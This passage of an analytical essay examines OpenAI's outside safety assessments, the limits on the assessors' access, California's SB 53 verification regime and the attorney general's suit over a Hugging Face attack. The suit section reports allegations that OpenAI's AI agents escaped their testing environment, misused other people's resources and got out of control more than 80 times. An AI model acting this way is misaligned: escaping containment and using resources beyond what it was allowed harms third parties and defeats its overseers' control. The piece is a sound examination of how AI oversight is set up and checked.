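The assessors should also have enough time to do better than their predecessors. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers investigated on site for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days between them. Six people from Apollo working full time for four months would have about 500 working days. The earlier investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's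 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

### Whether this is employee-level access

Critics compare the agreements with Altman's pledge of 12 September, a response to Anthropic's pledge. METR had said in October that independent experiments would ideally require access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI concedes, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

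Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees from contacting the team about problems that managers would prefer to keep quiet.

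Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also object. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the investigators. He called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to withdraw quietly. The researchers' dispute with their former employer is relevant to weighing their objection, but so is their direct experience of how the company has dealt with outside assessors.

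OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, because Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has a stronger case under a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its promises under the accord. thezvi finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The first step of the procedure is useful here because the same agreements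 can satisfy one promise and fall short of another.

Narrow access is less of a problem for some questions than for others. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest RL run, so it may well find misbehaviour there that the company missed, but it cannot tell whether smaller runs have the same problem. Reading Slack would matter much more for investigating whether managers had ignored warnings than for measuring how often a model cheats.

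thezvi's more serious objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. An assessor could check whether each safety case was approved before the first job ran under it, and whether the jobs used the models and tools it describes. With the company's job records, this should take a few days and require no access to Slack or sensitive research. Transluce will already be reading safety cases, so OpenAI could add this check to the follow-up assessment the two plan for early 2027.

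Anthropic's equivalent is harder to judge because the company has not published its terms. Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, and the pledge was more ambitious, including employee-level access. But coverage of OpenAI's announcement in November still described Anthropic's programme as something the company had said it would do, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive was again proposing evaluators with this kind of access. A reviewer comparing the two companies should ask Anthropic for the details that OpenAI's assessors have already made public, including the assessors' names, the length of their stay, the limits on their access and the rules for publication.

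### Verification under California's law

Governments can demand records that companies would not volunteer. In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 10 November 2026), Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven co-authors examine how California should use that power. They describe the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to avoid two risks. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to verify their claims.

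How well this works will depend on decisions that California has yet to make or refine. Ziosi and her co-authors highlight which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The level of detail matters especially for timing, because the state can check whether a company produced its safety evidence on time only if the company's framework ties that evidence to an event the state can date, such as employees' first use of a model.

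The report also recommends that California strengthen its network of evaluators and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Its list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. After finishing their work on the report, one author joined Anthropic, one adviser joined OpenAI, and another author joined the California office that receives companies' risk summaries. Another author works at Transluce. The report rightly discloses these affiliations, but a state that wants independent reviewers will often have to choose among people who recently worked for the companies or soon will.

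### California's suit against OpenAI

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has ruled on its allegations.

Bonta's central allegation is, in effect, that the evidence did not support OpenAI's public assurances. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had failed to follow its own internal policies. He claims that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. He says OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when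 Hugging Face told it.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI also admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The International Business Times UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. A count without dates or severity ratings shows that containment failed repeatedly, but not whether it was getting better or worse.

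Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has disclosed. Bonta accuses it of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general. He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Other companies have reported breaches by their models, but that does not rebut the charge that OpenAI's statements about its own oversight were misleading.

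Bonta is asking for court orders, the return of any improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count far more violations, such as one for each person who saw a misleading statement. An order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the money.

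The case could also reveal the dates that outsiders lack. If it goes ahead, the state can seek internal policies, monitoring logs and approval records through the court, and OpenAI would need good legal grounds to withhold them. Some of that material would probably stay sealed to protect trade secrets and security, but a judge could still compare what the company told the public about its safeguards with what its staff knew when each experiment began.
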